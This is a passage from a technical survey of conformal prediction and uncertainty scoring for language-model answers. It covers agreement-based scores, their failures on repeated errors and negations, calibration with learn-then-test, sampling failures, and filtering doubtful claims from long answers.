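A score of 0.54 is almost the highest possible for five responses. Every response has a cosine of 1 with itself, and no squared cosine exceeds 1, so the sum of the squared cosines is between 1 and n. Hence eᵢ lies between 1 and √n, and the score lies between 0 and 1 − 1/√n. The upper limit is 0.55 for five responses and 0.78 for 20. Scores from batches of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable, and it is safest to sample the same number of responses for every question.

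The score also does little to reveal disagreement between groups of equal size. If ten responses split into two groups of five, with cosines of 1 within each group and 0 between them, all ten score 0.29 and none stands out. Near-unanimity causes a different problem. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions from Google searches, Pang and colleagues often found so little variety among the responses that the scores were nearly tied, and their method worked less well there.

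However, the score needs no token probabilities or reference answers. It works with any model that returns text, and the embedding model can be small.

### When agreement misleads

Frequency, entropy and the Gram-matrix score all treat agreement among responses as a sign of reliability. In the example, any threshold between 0.17 and 0.54 removes the fifth response, even if it is the only correct one.

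Models often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all the sampled answers had the same meaning, they were wrong nearly half the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy distinguished these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the model and dataset, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. Semantic entropy does poorly on repeated errors almost by definition, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. But token likelihood also did poorly on them (0.46 to 0.63), and P(True) did only somewhat better (0.53 to 0.75). Larger models made fewer of the errors that vary, but about as many of the repeated ones, or slightly more.

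Some shared mistakes come from training text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy. Shared mistakes can also come from the prompt. *Pigeonholing* (2026) placed wrong answers in the conversation before asking seven models science questions. More than 75% of the models' wrong answers repeated one already in the conversation. Their answers also varied less, so a score based on agreement would have rated them more reliable.

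Reasoning leaves fewer errors to find, but it makes agreement between samples a weaker guide to those that remain. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match, using two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%.

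A second model can help, because different models often make different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made the same error every time, Llama3.1-70B also repeated that error on only 9.6%. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes a case in which one model wrote three different-looking programs with the same bug. Because the programs behaved identically, they formed one group and the model looked certain. Pooling programs from several models made such large groups of wrong programs much rarer. This requires running the other models, which may still share misconceptions that are widespread in training text.

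### What embeddings miss

Another weakness of the Gram-matrix score is that embeddings reflect wording and topic more reliably than what a sentence asserts. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with a version that changed "may be available" to "may very well be available", and 0.98 with a negated version. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the usual definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on shared topic and leaves out negation.

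Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a filter meant to flag rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It caught none of 56 such rewrites, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" (cosine similarity 0.96). All 56 had cosine similarities of at least 0.83, as did the harmless rewrites. Embeddings do contain some information about reversals. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. However, these tests had only ten pairs per condition, and in ordinary text a reversal usually shares far more words with the original than a paraphrase does. A model trained to check whether one sentence implies another was also unreliable, with an AUROC of 0.83 on one set of examples but 0.53, about chance, on a separately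 written set.

Suppose the fifth response in the earlier example says the opposite of the other four but still has a cosine of 0.9 with each. All five responses then have a Gram-matrix score of 0.08, so no threshold can separate the fifth from the others.

Squaring the cosines also makes the score miss vectors that point in opposite directions. If the fifth response had a cosine of −0.9 with each of the others, squaring would remove the minus sign and all five would again score 0.08. Setting negative cosines to zero before squaring would fix this and keep the same bounds, but it would not help with the reversals that Frias tested, because their cosines were strongly positive. The choice of encoder therefore matters more than the squaring for detecting contradictions between responses.

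### Comparing scores at equal coverage

A score that produces smaller sets may simply be missing more right answers, so a fair comparison holds coverage fixed. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, combined several of the signals above into one reliability score. They sampled 20 responses to each question and scored response j as

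$$F_j=\left(\frac{n_j}{n_{\max}}\right)^{\gamma}\sigma\!\left(w_u\tilde U_j+w_s\tilde S_j\right).$$

The first factor compares the size of the response's group, nⱼ, with the largest group for that question, and γ sets how strongly this counts. Ũⱼ is a confidence measure based on token probabilities, and S̃ⱼ is the response's average similarity to the other 19. Both are rescaled within each question, weighted by w_u and w_s, and passed through σ, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A higher F means a more reliable response, so 1 − F serves as the nonconformity score. If no two responses agree, every group has one member, so the first factor is 1 for all responses and excludes none of them, which suits a question on which the model is uncertain.

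Li and colleagues then tested variants of the score with different components and recalibrated each one. Coverage stayed broadly the same, as the theory predicts, but the average set size changed noticeably.

*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) shows the same pattern for sets of sentences selected from a text. With 100 labelled examples per dataset for calibration, average coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target on all seven datasets. Combining several model-based scores improved the ranking of the sentences, and the resulting sets left out more of the text at the same coverage. A plain average of the scores worked best.

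More elaborate scores don't always perform better. Azizi compared six methods at matched coverage, using three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and six question sets, and found no clear best method. On AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions, a simple method based on the share of the largest group gave the smallest prediction sets for one model (an average of 1.00 groups, against 1.55 to 1.92 for the other methods) and the largest for another (1.38, against about 1.07). It also missed the target coverage in nine of the 18 combinations of model and question set, while the other methods missed it in seven. Azizi's own refinement, which weighs ambiguity and ignorance separately, barely changed the average size of the prediction sets.

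A high AUROC does not replace such a comparison, because semantic entropy can separate easy questions from hard ones very well and still be unable to shorten a list of candidates for a single question. Althoubi found a similar gap between measuring confidence and using it. Across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, weighting votes by confidence never significantly beat a plain majority vote after correcting for the number of comparisons. The two votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

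Even coverage and set size together can be misleading if the score and the correctness check share a fault. Azizi kept one model's responses to trivia questions fixed and changed only the encoder, which grouped the responses and matched them to the reference answers. With the standard encoder, the sets averaged 1.82 groups and coverage was 81%. With another, the sets averaged 1.00 group and coverage was 100%, because the encoder placed the texts so close together that different answers merged and every reference answer matched a response. It is therefore worth reading a sample of the groups and matches by hand before comparing scores.

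## Building sets that contain a correct answer

Once the user has chosen a score, building the sets takes six steps:

1. Sample the same number of responses, say 20, to each calibration question, with the model, prompt and settings that the deployed system will use.
2. Merge equivalent responses into groups.
3. Give each group a nonconformity score.
4. Compare each group with the reference answer and record the lowest score of any correct group. If no group is correct, record infinity.
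5. Choose the threshold from the recorded scores by the rule of split conformal prediction.
6. For a new question, repeat the first three steps and return every group whose score is at or below the threshold.

Step 4 uses the lowest score because one correct answer in the set is enough. A question whose responses are all wrong has an infinite score, and enough of these scores make the threshold infinite. Suppose there are 19 calibration questions and alpha is 0.1, so the threshold is again the 18th smallest score. If all the responses to one question are wrong, the threshold is still finite. If this happens on two questions, the threshold is infinite. The system then returns every group for every question, but the set still contains no correct answer when all the responses are wrong.

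Some earlier methods left the failed questions out of the calibration set, which makes the threshold finite again. But the guarantee then covers only questions for which the model produces at least one correct response, and nobody can tell at deployment which questions those are. If 15% of questions have no correct response, a method that covers 90% of the others covers about 77% of all questions.

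### Conformal Language Modeling

Drawing 20 responses to every question is wasteful when the first response to an easy question is usually right. Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, sampled one response at a time and applied three rules:

- **Quality.** Discard the response if the model's length-corrected likelihood for it is below a threshold.
- **Duplicates.** Discard the response if its word overlap with one already in the set is above a second threshold.
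- **Stopping.** Otherwise add it to the set, and stop once confidence in the whole set reaches a third threshold. Sampling also stops at a fixed maximum number of responses.

The paper tested three measures of confidence in the set: the number of responses in it, the likelihood of the best one, and the sum of the likelihoods. Because questions vary in difficulty, drawing a fixed number of responses gives too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones. Counting would be enough if all questions were equally hard. For example, if each response had an independent 30% chance of being correct, seven responses would include a correct one about 92% of the time.

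The rule from conformal risk control can't set these thresholds because it requires a single threshold and a loss that never rises as that threshold loosens. Here, loosening the quality rule can raise the loss, because admitting more responses makes the sum of their likelihoods reach the stopping threshold sooner, and sampling may end before a correct response appears.

Quach and colleagues therefore used learn-then-test, a method from *Learn then Test* (2021) that treats calibration as a series of hypothesis tests:

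1. List a finite number of settings, each a combination of the three thresholds.
2. Run each setting on the n calibration questions and count its misses, m.
3. Test the hypothesis that the setting's true miss rate is above α. The p-value is the probability of so few misses if the true rate were exactly α:

$$p=P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\alpha)\le m\big).$$

4. Keep the settings that pass, after a correction for the number of tests. The correction holds the probability of keeping even one bad setting to at most δ, a second error level that the user chooses.
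5. Among the settings kept, use the one that costs least. Quach and colleagues defined cost by the size of the sets and the share of samples drawn after the first correct response.

Choosing the most efficient setting on the calibration data is safe here because step 4 already accounts for every setting that might be chosen. In split conformal prediction, doing so would break the guarantee.

Learn-then-test gives a stronger guarantee than marginal coverage. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen system's true coverage is at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires fewer misses on the calibration set. With 100 calibration questions and α = 0.1, conformal risk control accepts a threshold with up to nine misses. Learn-then-test with δ = 0.05 accepts at most four when the user tests a single setting, because the p-value is 0.024 for four misses and 0.058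 for five. If the user tests ten settings and divides δ equally among them, it accepts at most two misses for each.

Quach and colleagues used part of the calibration data to find the most promising settings, then tested these in order on the rest of the data. This avoided dividing δ among thousands of settings. If no setting passes, the system declines the task. The method assumes that the questions are independent draws from one distribution, a stricter condition than exchangeability.

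The experiments used models that are now well out of date. LLaMA-13B answered questions from TriviaQA, and a response was correct only if it matched a reference answer exactly. Smaller models wrote news summaries and reports on chest X-rays. Over 100 trials, the average miss rate was often close to the target and never above it. On the trivia questions, the two likelihood-based confidence measures gave sets that were on average, over the achievable targets, less than half as large as those from counting. On the longer texts, counting gave sets of similar size but drew more unnecessary samples than the best-likelihood measure.

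The guarantee these sets provide depends on how correctness is tested. A news summary counted as acceptable if its word overlap with a human-written summary exceeded 0.35, which a summary containing a false statement could easily do. An X-ray report counted as acceptable if an automatic labeller gave it the same 14 labels as a radiologist's report. This second test is closer to what a reader needs, but it still depends on the labeller's accuracy.

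The method is also a poor fit for questions with a short list of options. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) adapted it to MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and found a higher risk that it would return no set. Changing the duplicate rule to reduce this risk produced invalid sets. When the options are known in advance, ordinary split conformal prediction is simpler and works better.

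### Correct answers that were never sampled

As with the help desk's outdated rule, no threshold can include a correct answer that the model never sampled. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens on TriviaQA. The table shows the share of questions for which two sizes of Llama 3.1 sampled no correct response. In the first two rows, a response is correct if its similarity to the reference answer reaches a cut-off. In the last two, the response and the reference answer must imply each other.

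| Model and test of correctness | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 8B, similarity of at least 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| 8B, mutual implication | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| 70B, mutual implication | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

Drawing more samples helps, but each additional sample helps less. Going from five to 20 samples reduced the 8B model's failures under mutual implication by seven percentage points. The larger model did better with five samples than the 8B model did with 20. The test of correctness matters even more than the number of samples or the choice of model. With 20 samples from the 8B model, a 95% target is easy to reach under the loosest test but impossible under the strictest. A low failure rate may therefore only mean that the test accepts wrong answers.

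Another approach is to change the distribution that responses are sampled from. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) treats the language model as a starting distribution and calibrates a family of modified distributions rather than a stopping rule. In principle, this could make correct answers more likely to appear, whereas a filter can only remove responses.

### The lowest achievable error level

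Li and colleagues compute a limit on what sampling can achieve before they choose a threshold. Let lᵢ be 1 if every response to calibration question i is wrong, and 0 otherwise. Their minimum achievable risk is

$$\alpha_{\min}=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i .$$

They then choose a threshold using the rule from conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if the set contains no correct answer. Their theorem guarantees a miss rate of at most α for every α at or above this minimum.

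The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six datasets of 4,000 questions, including medical and financial ones. Li and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question, used half the questions for calibration and repeated the random split 100 times. Coverage typically fell short of the target below the minimum, but was close to the target or higher above it. Using 10% of the questions for calibration instead of half made little difference to coverage or set size. Merging responses with a similarity above 0.9 made the sets smaller.

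The formula gives a minimum α that is slightly too low, though. Suppose 300 of 2,000 calibration questions have no correct response. The formula gives a minimum of 300/2001, or about 0.1499. But the threshold rule adds 1 to the number of misses to allow for the new question. Even the loosest threshold leaves 300 misses, so the rule needs an α of at least 301/2001, or about 0.1504. A target of α = 0.15 is therefore achievable according to the theorem, but no threshold satisfies the rule.

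Li and colleagues write that they bound the new question's loss by 1, but their formula leaves out this term, which amounts to setting the loss to 0. The last line of their proof then assumes that the chosen threshold satisfies the rule, which fails for an alpha between 300/2001 and 301/2001. Hu and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, keep the term in their later bound and get 301/2001.

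The theorem still does not apply if the procedure returns every response when no threshold passes. Angelopoulos and colleagues require the loosest setting to have a loss of at most α on every question, and here its loss is 1 on 300 of them. If sampling produces no correct answer for 15.5% of all questions, returning every response has an error rate of 15.5%, which is above the target.

A sound alternative is to switch the system off when no threshold passes and count this as no error. The proof of conformal risk control is then valid again, because whenever a threshold passes, its average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α even if the new question's loss is 1, so the comparison with λ′ still holds.

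With 2,000 calibration questions, the gap is 1/2001, or 0.05 percentage points, and with 50 it would be about two points. Chance variation matters more than this gap at either size. If the true failure rate is 15%, the rate observed on 2,000 questions has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points.

This noise exposes a weakness in any guarantee that averages over calibration sets. Suppose the true rate at which sampling fails is 16% of questions and the target is α = 0.15. About one calibration set in ten will have few enough failures for a threshold to pass, and every system deployed as a result will miss at least 16% of the time. The average guarantee still holds easily, because it counts no errors for the other nine in ten, which produce no system.

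Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, address this with an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. For 300 failures in 2,000 questions, the 95% limit is about 0.164, so a user would have to accept an alpha of at least that. Their method finds the smallest number of samples for which the limit is low enough, and it abstains if even the largest permitted number is not enough. It then filters the responses, with a second error level, β, for the risk that the filter removes every correct one. The two risks combine to

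$$\alpha+\beta-\alpha\beta .$$

With both set at 0.05, the limit is 9.75%. On TriviaQA, the five models they tested had average miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9%. They say the combined limit holds with high confidence, but the filter uses conformal risk control, which bounds the risk only on average over calibration sets. The high confidence therefore applies only to the first step.

Wang, Fan and Wang calibrate the filter only on questions that have a correct response. Hu and colleagues keep all the questions by scoring the reference answer, which is always available during calibration. They add an upper limit on the rate of sampling failures to the filter's error level. If sampling fails on 300 of 2,000 questions and the filter's error level is 0.05, the total error level is about 0.20.

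This requires the extra assumption that the scores of the reference answers in calibration are exchangeable with the score of the best correct response to a new question on which sampling succeeds. That is unlikely to be exactly true, since the calibration set includes the hard questions on which sampling failed. Hu and colleagues argue that the mismatch is conservative, because including these questions can only loosen the threshold. In their tests on TriviaQA, the miss rate stayed below the limit for all eight models, but the sets were larger than calibration on successful questions alone would give.

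The first step in calibration is therefore to count the questions for which no sampled response is correct. If their share is already close to the chosen alpha, a better score can't help, and the user has to sample more responses, use a stronger model or accept a higher error level.

### Predicting which questions have a correct response

The minimum is an average over all questions, and some kinds of question are much worse than others. Azizi calls a question "matchable" if one of the groups of sampled responses matches the reference answer. His method, CAELUM, has the model reword each question in five ways and answer each version ten times, which gives 50 responses.

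Even with 50 responses, coverage reached the 90% target in only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set. In 16 of the 18, coverage equaled the share of matchable questions. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, both figures were 36.7%. When more than 10% of calibration questions have no correct response, their infinite scores raise the threshold until the system returns nearly everything, so coverage equals the share of matchable questions. Larger models did not remove the problem. The match rate rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size.

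Azizi therefore trained a simple classifier to predict from the wording of a question, before any sampling, whether it would be matchable. The system is then calibrated separately on the questions that the classifier accepts. Let ρ be the share of accepted questions that turn out to have no correct response. Azizi proves that

$$1-\alpha-\rho\;\le\;P(\text{correct answer in the set}\mid\text{accepted})\;\le\;1-\rho .$$

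The upper limit holds because no set can cover the unmatchable questions. The lower limit holds because calibration within the accepted group reduces coverage by at most a further α. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, coverage in the group is between 70% and 80%. A perfect classifier would restore coverage to 90%, but only for the questions it accepted.

Across the 78 evaluations in which the classifier was good enough to use, mean coverage was 0.74 in the accepted group and 0.65 overall. The accepted group's coverage was higher because the method picked out questions that were easier to cover, not because it improved coverage on the same questions. By the limits above, an average of 0.74 at α = 0.1 means that roughly 16% to 26% of the accepted questions had no correct response after all. The classifier was only moderately accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.67. On PopQA, a set of factual questions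 on which all the models did badly, 19 of 20 evaluations still fell short of the target by more than Azizi's tolerance.

The prediction may be more useful for deciding what to do with a question than for calibration. A system could send the rejected questions to a search tool or a person before generating 50 responses to them. Some evidence suggests that one classifier could serve several models. Classifiers trained on one model's results predicted another's with an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the model they were trained on. But Azizi used the same questions for training and testing, so the figures don't show how well the classifiers would work on new questions.

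### Estimating what has not appeared

A system can also check the responses for signs that something is missing. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) lets a set include one more candidate, "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model has not produced. A set that includes it always covers the correct answer, so any coverage target is achievable. But such a set is of little use because it rules out none of the unseen answers, so the method aims to include "everything else" as rarely as possible.

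Noorani and colleagues rely on an old statistical idea, the Good–Turing estimate, which uses things seen once to estimate the probability of things not yet seen. If t responses contain N₁ answers that appeared exactly once and N₂ that appeared exactly twice, then

$$\text{unseen probability}\approx\frac{N_1}{t},\qquad \text{reduction from one more sample}\approx\frac{2N_2}{t^2}.$$

The second estimate is Noorani and colleagues' own. Suppose 20 responses fall into groups of 9, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three answers appeared once, so the estimated probability that the next response will be new is 3/20, or 15%. Two answers appeared twice, so one more sample should reduce this by about 4/400, or one percentage point. The system keeps sampling while the expected reduction is above a cut-off, which they set on separate data so that the average number of samples stays within a budget.

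The calibration step gives each answer that appeared a score of 1 minus its estimated probability. "Everything else" gets a score of 2 minus the unseen probability, so it scores 1.85 in the example. That score is always at least 1, so "everything else" enters the set only after all the answers the model produced. If a calibration question's correct answer never appeared, the calibration step records the score of "everything else" for that question. Every question then has a finite score, so the usual proof applies.

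Noorani and colleagues compared their method with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant of it on three reasoning benchmarks. They gave all three methods the extra "everything else" candidate and the same average number of samples. On school mathematics problems from GSM8K, with a target of 95%, their method's sets included "everything else" 16% of the time, compared with 70% for Conformal Language Modeling and 61% for the variant. On questions about dates, with a target of 70%, the figures were 25%, 32% and 51%, respectively. Part of the improvement came from returning more of the sampled answers, which also made the sets larger.

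This estimate is weak because it concerns what the model might write next, which can differ from what is true. On 20 of the help desk's 100 questions, all ten responses repeated an outdated rule. No answer appeared exactly once, so the estimated unseen probability is zero and "everything else" gets the highest possible score, 2. To reach 90% coverage, the threshold has to rise to 2, so the coverage guarantee still holds, but every set includes "everything else" and is no longer useful.

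Azizi's comparison suggests that this is a serious problem on factual questions. Across 29 combinations of model and question set, the Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of 0.55 for identifying questions with no correct response, little better than chance. Azizi's own detector, which also examines the sampled responses, reached 0.78. The calibration step from Noorani and colleagues flagged 85% of questions as possibly having an unseen answer, against 46% for Azizi's detector, and both exceeded the 90% coverage target. Azizi sampled exactly 50 responses per question, so the comparison did not test the rule for when to stop sampling.

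### Adding the reference answer to the candidates

*COPU* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct remedy, which is to sample several responses and add the reference answer if it is not among them. The nonconformity scores come from the probability the model assigns to each candidate. Because every candidate list contains a correct answer, the split conformal proof applies at any error level. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, measured coverage was 74.5% for a target of 75%, and about as close for the other targets, which ranged from 68% to 74%.

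They add the reference answer for the test questions as well as the calibration questions, so the 74.5% is the probability that the correct answer would pass the threshold if someone supplied it. A deployed system can't add reference answers for new questions because they are unknown. Its set can contain a correct answer only if the model samples one. If the model sampled a correct answer for 80% of questions, coverage could not exceed 80%, even if a test with the reference answers added had shown 95%.

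The method is still useful for comparing how uncertain different models are on a benchmark, where every question has a reference answer. It also suits tasks in which the candidates come from outside the model, such as a complete list of product codes or possible diagnoses, provided the list is sure to include the right one. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by using the reference answer only in calibration and accounting for sampling failures separately.

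### Sets of next tokens

If the task is to predict only the next token, sampling is unnecessary, because the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The difficulty is the number of candidates. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* tests the usual procedure on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The procedure adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold, which was 0.985 for a coverage target of 90%. On average, the 100 most likely tokens held 96% of the probability. Reaching 98.5% required hundreds more tokens with tiny probabilities, and the average set contained 847 tokens.

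Vocabulary masking removes tokens that are very unlikely to be correct before calibration. The researchers first removed control symbols and unused entries. They then removed every token whose probability never exceeded 0.00001 on 1,000 separate examples, which left 55,721 tokens. The average set fell to 142 tokens, with coverage of 90.8%. Masking has the same weakness as sampling, because no threshold can bring back a correct token that the mask has removed. If the mask keeps the correct token with probability p, the guarantee drops from 1 − α to (1 − α)p. With α = 0.1 and p = 0.99, the guarantee is 89.1%.

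Also sharpening the probabilities, which gives the most likely tokens a larger share, reduced the average set to 4.3 tokens with 89.7% coverage. This result needs more caution because the researchers chose the amount of sharpening on the calibration set, which breaks exchangeability. They also report only 76.4% coverage for sharpening without the mask. Correct calibration on 3,000 examples should have kept coverage close to 90% regardless of the sharpening, so there was probably an error in the procedure.

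Even a valid next-token set gives little assurance about a complete answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and each independently has a 90% chance of being in its set, all 20 are in their sets only about 12% of the time.

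## Removing doubtful claims from a long answer

A long answer is rarely entirely correct. If a biography makes 25 claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, only about 28% of such biographies contain no error. Most biographies in a prediction set would therefore contain a mistake. It is more practical to return one biography with its most doubtful claims removed, using calibration to set how many to remove.

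### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced this approach under the name conformal factuality. It has five steps:

1. Split each calibration answer into separate claims and label each claim true or false. A language model usually does the splitting, and people or another model do the labelling.
2. Give every claim a confidence score, for example the share of other sampled answers that make the same claim.
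3. For each calibration answer, find the lowest cut-off that leaves no false claim.
4. Choose the threshold from these cut-offs by the rule of split conformal prediction.
5. Split and score a new answer in the same way, and delete every claim whose confidence is at or below the threshold.

The cut-off in step 3 equals the confidence of the most convincing false claim. If pᵢⱼ is the confidence of claim j in answer i, the cut-off is

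$$r_i=\max\{\,p_{ij} : \text{claim } j \text{ is false}\,\},$$

or 0 if the answer has no false claim. It serves as the nonconformity score of the whole answer.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a model's answer about Marie Curie makes five claims:

| Claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.95 | Yes |
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.90 | Yes |
| She and Pierre Curie discovered radium | 0.85 | Yes |
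| She died in 1936 | 0.70 | No, in 1934 |
| She was the first woman to become a professor at the University of Paris | 0.60 | Yes |

If this is a calibration answer, its cut-off is 0.70, which removes the false date and the true claim below it. With 19 calibration answers and alpha at 0.1, the threshold is the 18th smallest cut-off. If that is 0.88, a new answer with the same five confidence scores would keep only its first two claims, losing two true ones along with the false one.

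The guarantee follows from the same rank argument as before. With probability at least 90%, the new answer's unknown cut-off is at or below the threshold, in which case all of the answer's false claims are removed.

An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false claims, and the proof depends on this. The strictest cut-off always works here, unlike with sets of sampled responses, so every calibration answer has a finite score and any alpha of at least 1/(n + 1) is achievable, even for a very poor model. However, a few bad answers can determine the threshold. If two of the 19 calibration answers contain a false claim with a confidence of 0.97 or more, the threshold is at least 0.97 and the whole answer about Curie is removed.

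Mohri and Hashimoto arrived at the method by treating a vague statement as a set of precise ones. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" stands for every more specific statement that implies it, including the correct one, which names a farm near Hodgenville. Deleting details makes this set larger and so more likely to contain the truth. The user receives a single text rather than the set.

In tests on GPT-4, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on questions from Google searches and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most claims. However, only 25 biographies had labels. With 25 calibration answers and a target of 80%, the true share of answers without a false claim has a standard deviation of about 7.6 percentage points. Later studies used thousands of answers, mostly labelled by a language model, and often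 found that much less of the answer remained.

### Thresholds that depend on the question

*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) makes three changes to address two weaknesses in the earlier filter. The filter's guarantee was only marginal, so it could fail more often on some topics than on others, and it deleted too many true claims.

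The first was to replace the single threshold with one that depends on features of the question and the answer, such as the topic or the length. Cherian and colleagues fit a function g(x), a weighted sum of the features, by quantile regression. With alpha at 0.1, each calibration answer adds a penalty for the distance between its cut-off and g(x), at 0.9 per unit if the cut-off lies above g(x) and 0.1 if it lies below. Minimizing the total penalty puts about 90% of the cut-offs at or below the fitted values. The fit also includes the new answer, with trial values in place of its unknown cut-off, which serves the same purpose as the "plus one" in ordinary calibration.

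If the features include an indicator for each group, a slightly randomised version of the method achieves exactly 1 − α within every group, even when groups overlap. For a numerical feature such as length, the method guarantees that deviations from the target cancel out when weighted by that feature. On biographies written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, the error rate of a single threshold varied with how often people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. The new method kept more claims about famous people and fewer about obscure ones, so its error rate stayed close to the target for both. The experiment allowed up to three false claims per biography in order to keep a useful amount of text.

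The second change lets the error level, alpha, depend on the question. The paper's example is an answer by GPT-3.5-Turbo about how often people need a shingles vaccine. A 90% guarantee removes nearly all of the answer, while a 63% guarantee keeps almost everything. The system therefore uses separate data to predict the smallest alpha that will preserve at least 70% of the claims, and it reports the resulting probability with the answer. These probabilities are calibrated, so between 70% and 80% of the answers given a probability in that range contain no false claim. On medical questions, the reported probabilities ranged from 50% to 85%. A reader who can check facts may well prefer a nearly complete answer with a 63% guarantee to a fragment with a 90% guarantee, but a varying error level doesn't suit an application that needs the same low error rate every time.

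The third change was to train the confidence score through the calibration step. Cherian and colleagues combined four existing scores and adjusted their weights to keep as many claims as possible after calibration. This is hard with gradient descent, the usual way of training a model, because a small change in a weight usually leaves every keep-or-delete decision the same, so the gradient is usually zero. The threshold also changes with the weights. They replaced each decision with a smooth curve between 0 and 1 to solve the first problem. For the second, they showed that a handful of calibration answers determine the fitted threshold, as the 18th smallest cut-off alone does in the simple case, so a weight's effect on the threshold follows from its effect on those few cut-offs. The final calibration uses separate data, so the guarantee still holds after training.

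At a target of 90%, the trained score kept an average of 39% of the claims in answers to medical questions, while scoring each claim by the share of sampled answers that repeat it kept 24%. A claim counted as true if GPT-3.5-Turbo labeled it as supported by a reference response, which another language model had generated for most questions.

Another way to keep more text is to limit the share of false claims among those that remain. Deleting a true claim raises this share, so ordinary conformal risk control does not apply. *Conformal Policy Control* starts from the strictest setting and loosens it only while the average loss (here, the share of false claims), with a safety margin, stays within the limit. Its guarantee needs extra assumptions about how smooth the losses are and how little the chosen setting depends on any one calibration example. On medical questions, it kept more of the true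 claims than existing methods.

### Raising retention and evening out coverage

In conformal factuality, the cut-off for an answer depends on a single claim. If the score overrates that claim, the answer gets a high cut-off, which raises the threshold for every answer. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) use all the claims instead in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*. Their method, MACI, sorts the claims from most to least probable, multiplies their probabilities in that order and keeps claims as long as the product stays at or above a calibrated threshold. For the five claims about Curie, the products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.73, 0.51 and 0.31, so a threshold of 0.7 would keep the first three.

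If errors were independent, each product would be the probability that every claim kept so far is true. The rule therefore accounts for the answer's length, unlike a fixed cut-off. A cut-off of 0.88 would keep all of 30 claims rated 0.90, although the chance that all 30 are true would be only about 4%.

MACI takes its probabilities from a weighted average of ratings by three large models, which often disagree about which claims are false, and it calibrates a separate threshold for each group of questions. Noh and colleagues compared it with Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold and with the method of Cherian and colleagues at a fixed error level. On a collection of medical questions, all three had overall coverage within about one percentage point of the target, but they kept very different shares of the claims:

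| Target | Single threshold | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

MACI also improved coverage within groups. With a target of 80%, coverage on the answers most at risk of false claims was 73% for the single threshold, 78% for the method of Cherian and colleagues and 80% for MACI. On biographies, Noh and colleagues let the older method adapt its error level until it kept nearly as many claims as MACI. Its coverage then fell to 72%, compared with 90% for MACI.

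The table does not show how much of the gain comes from the multiplication, because the method of Cherian and colleagues used scores from repeated sampling, while MACI used ratings from three models with about 70 billion parameters or more. Retention figures from different studies are hard to compare. Cherian and colleagues measured 24% retention for their untrained score, while this study reports 2% for the single threshold on much the same questions. On questions written by experts, MACI kept only 10% of claims at the 95% target.

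Separate thresholds require the system to know which group a question belongs to. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, avoid this by training a small neural network to predict, from the question's embedding, the threshold its answer will need. They divide each answer's scores by this prediction and calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. The network learns from separate data, so marginal coverage holds even if its predictions are poor.

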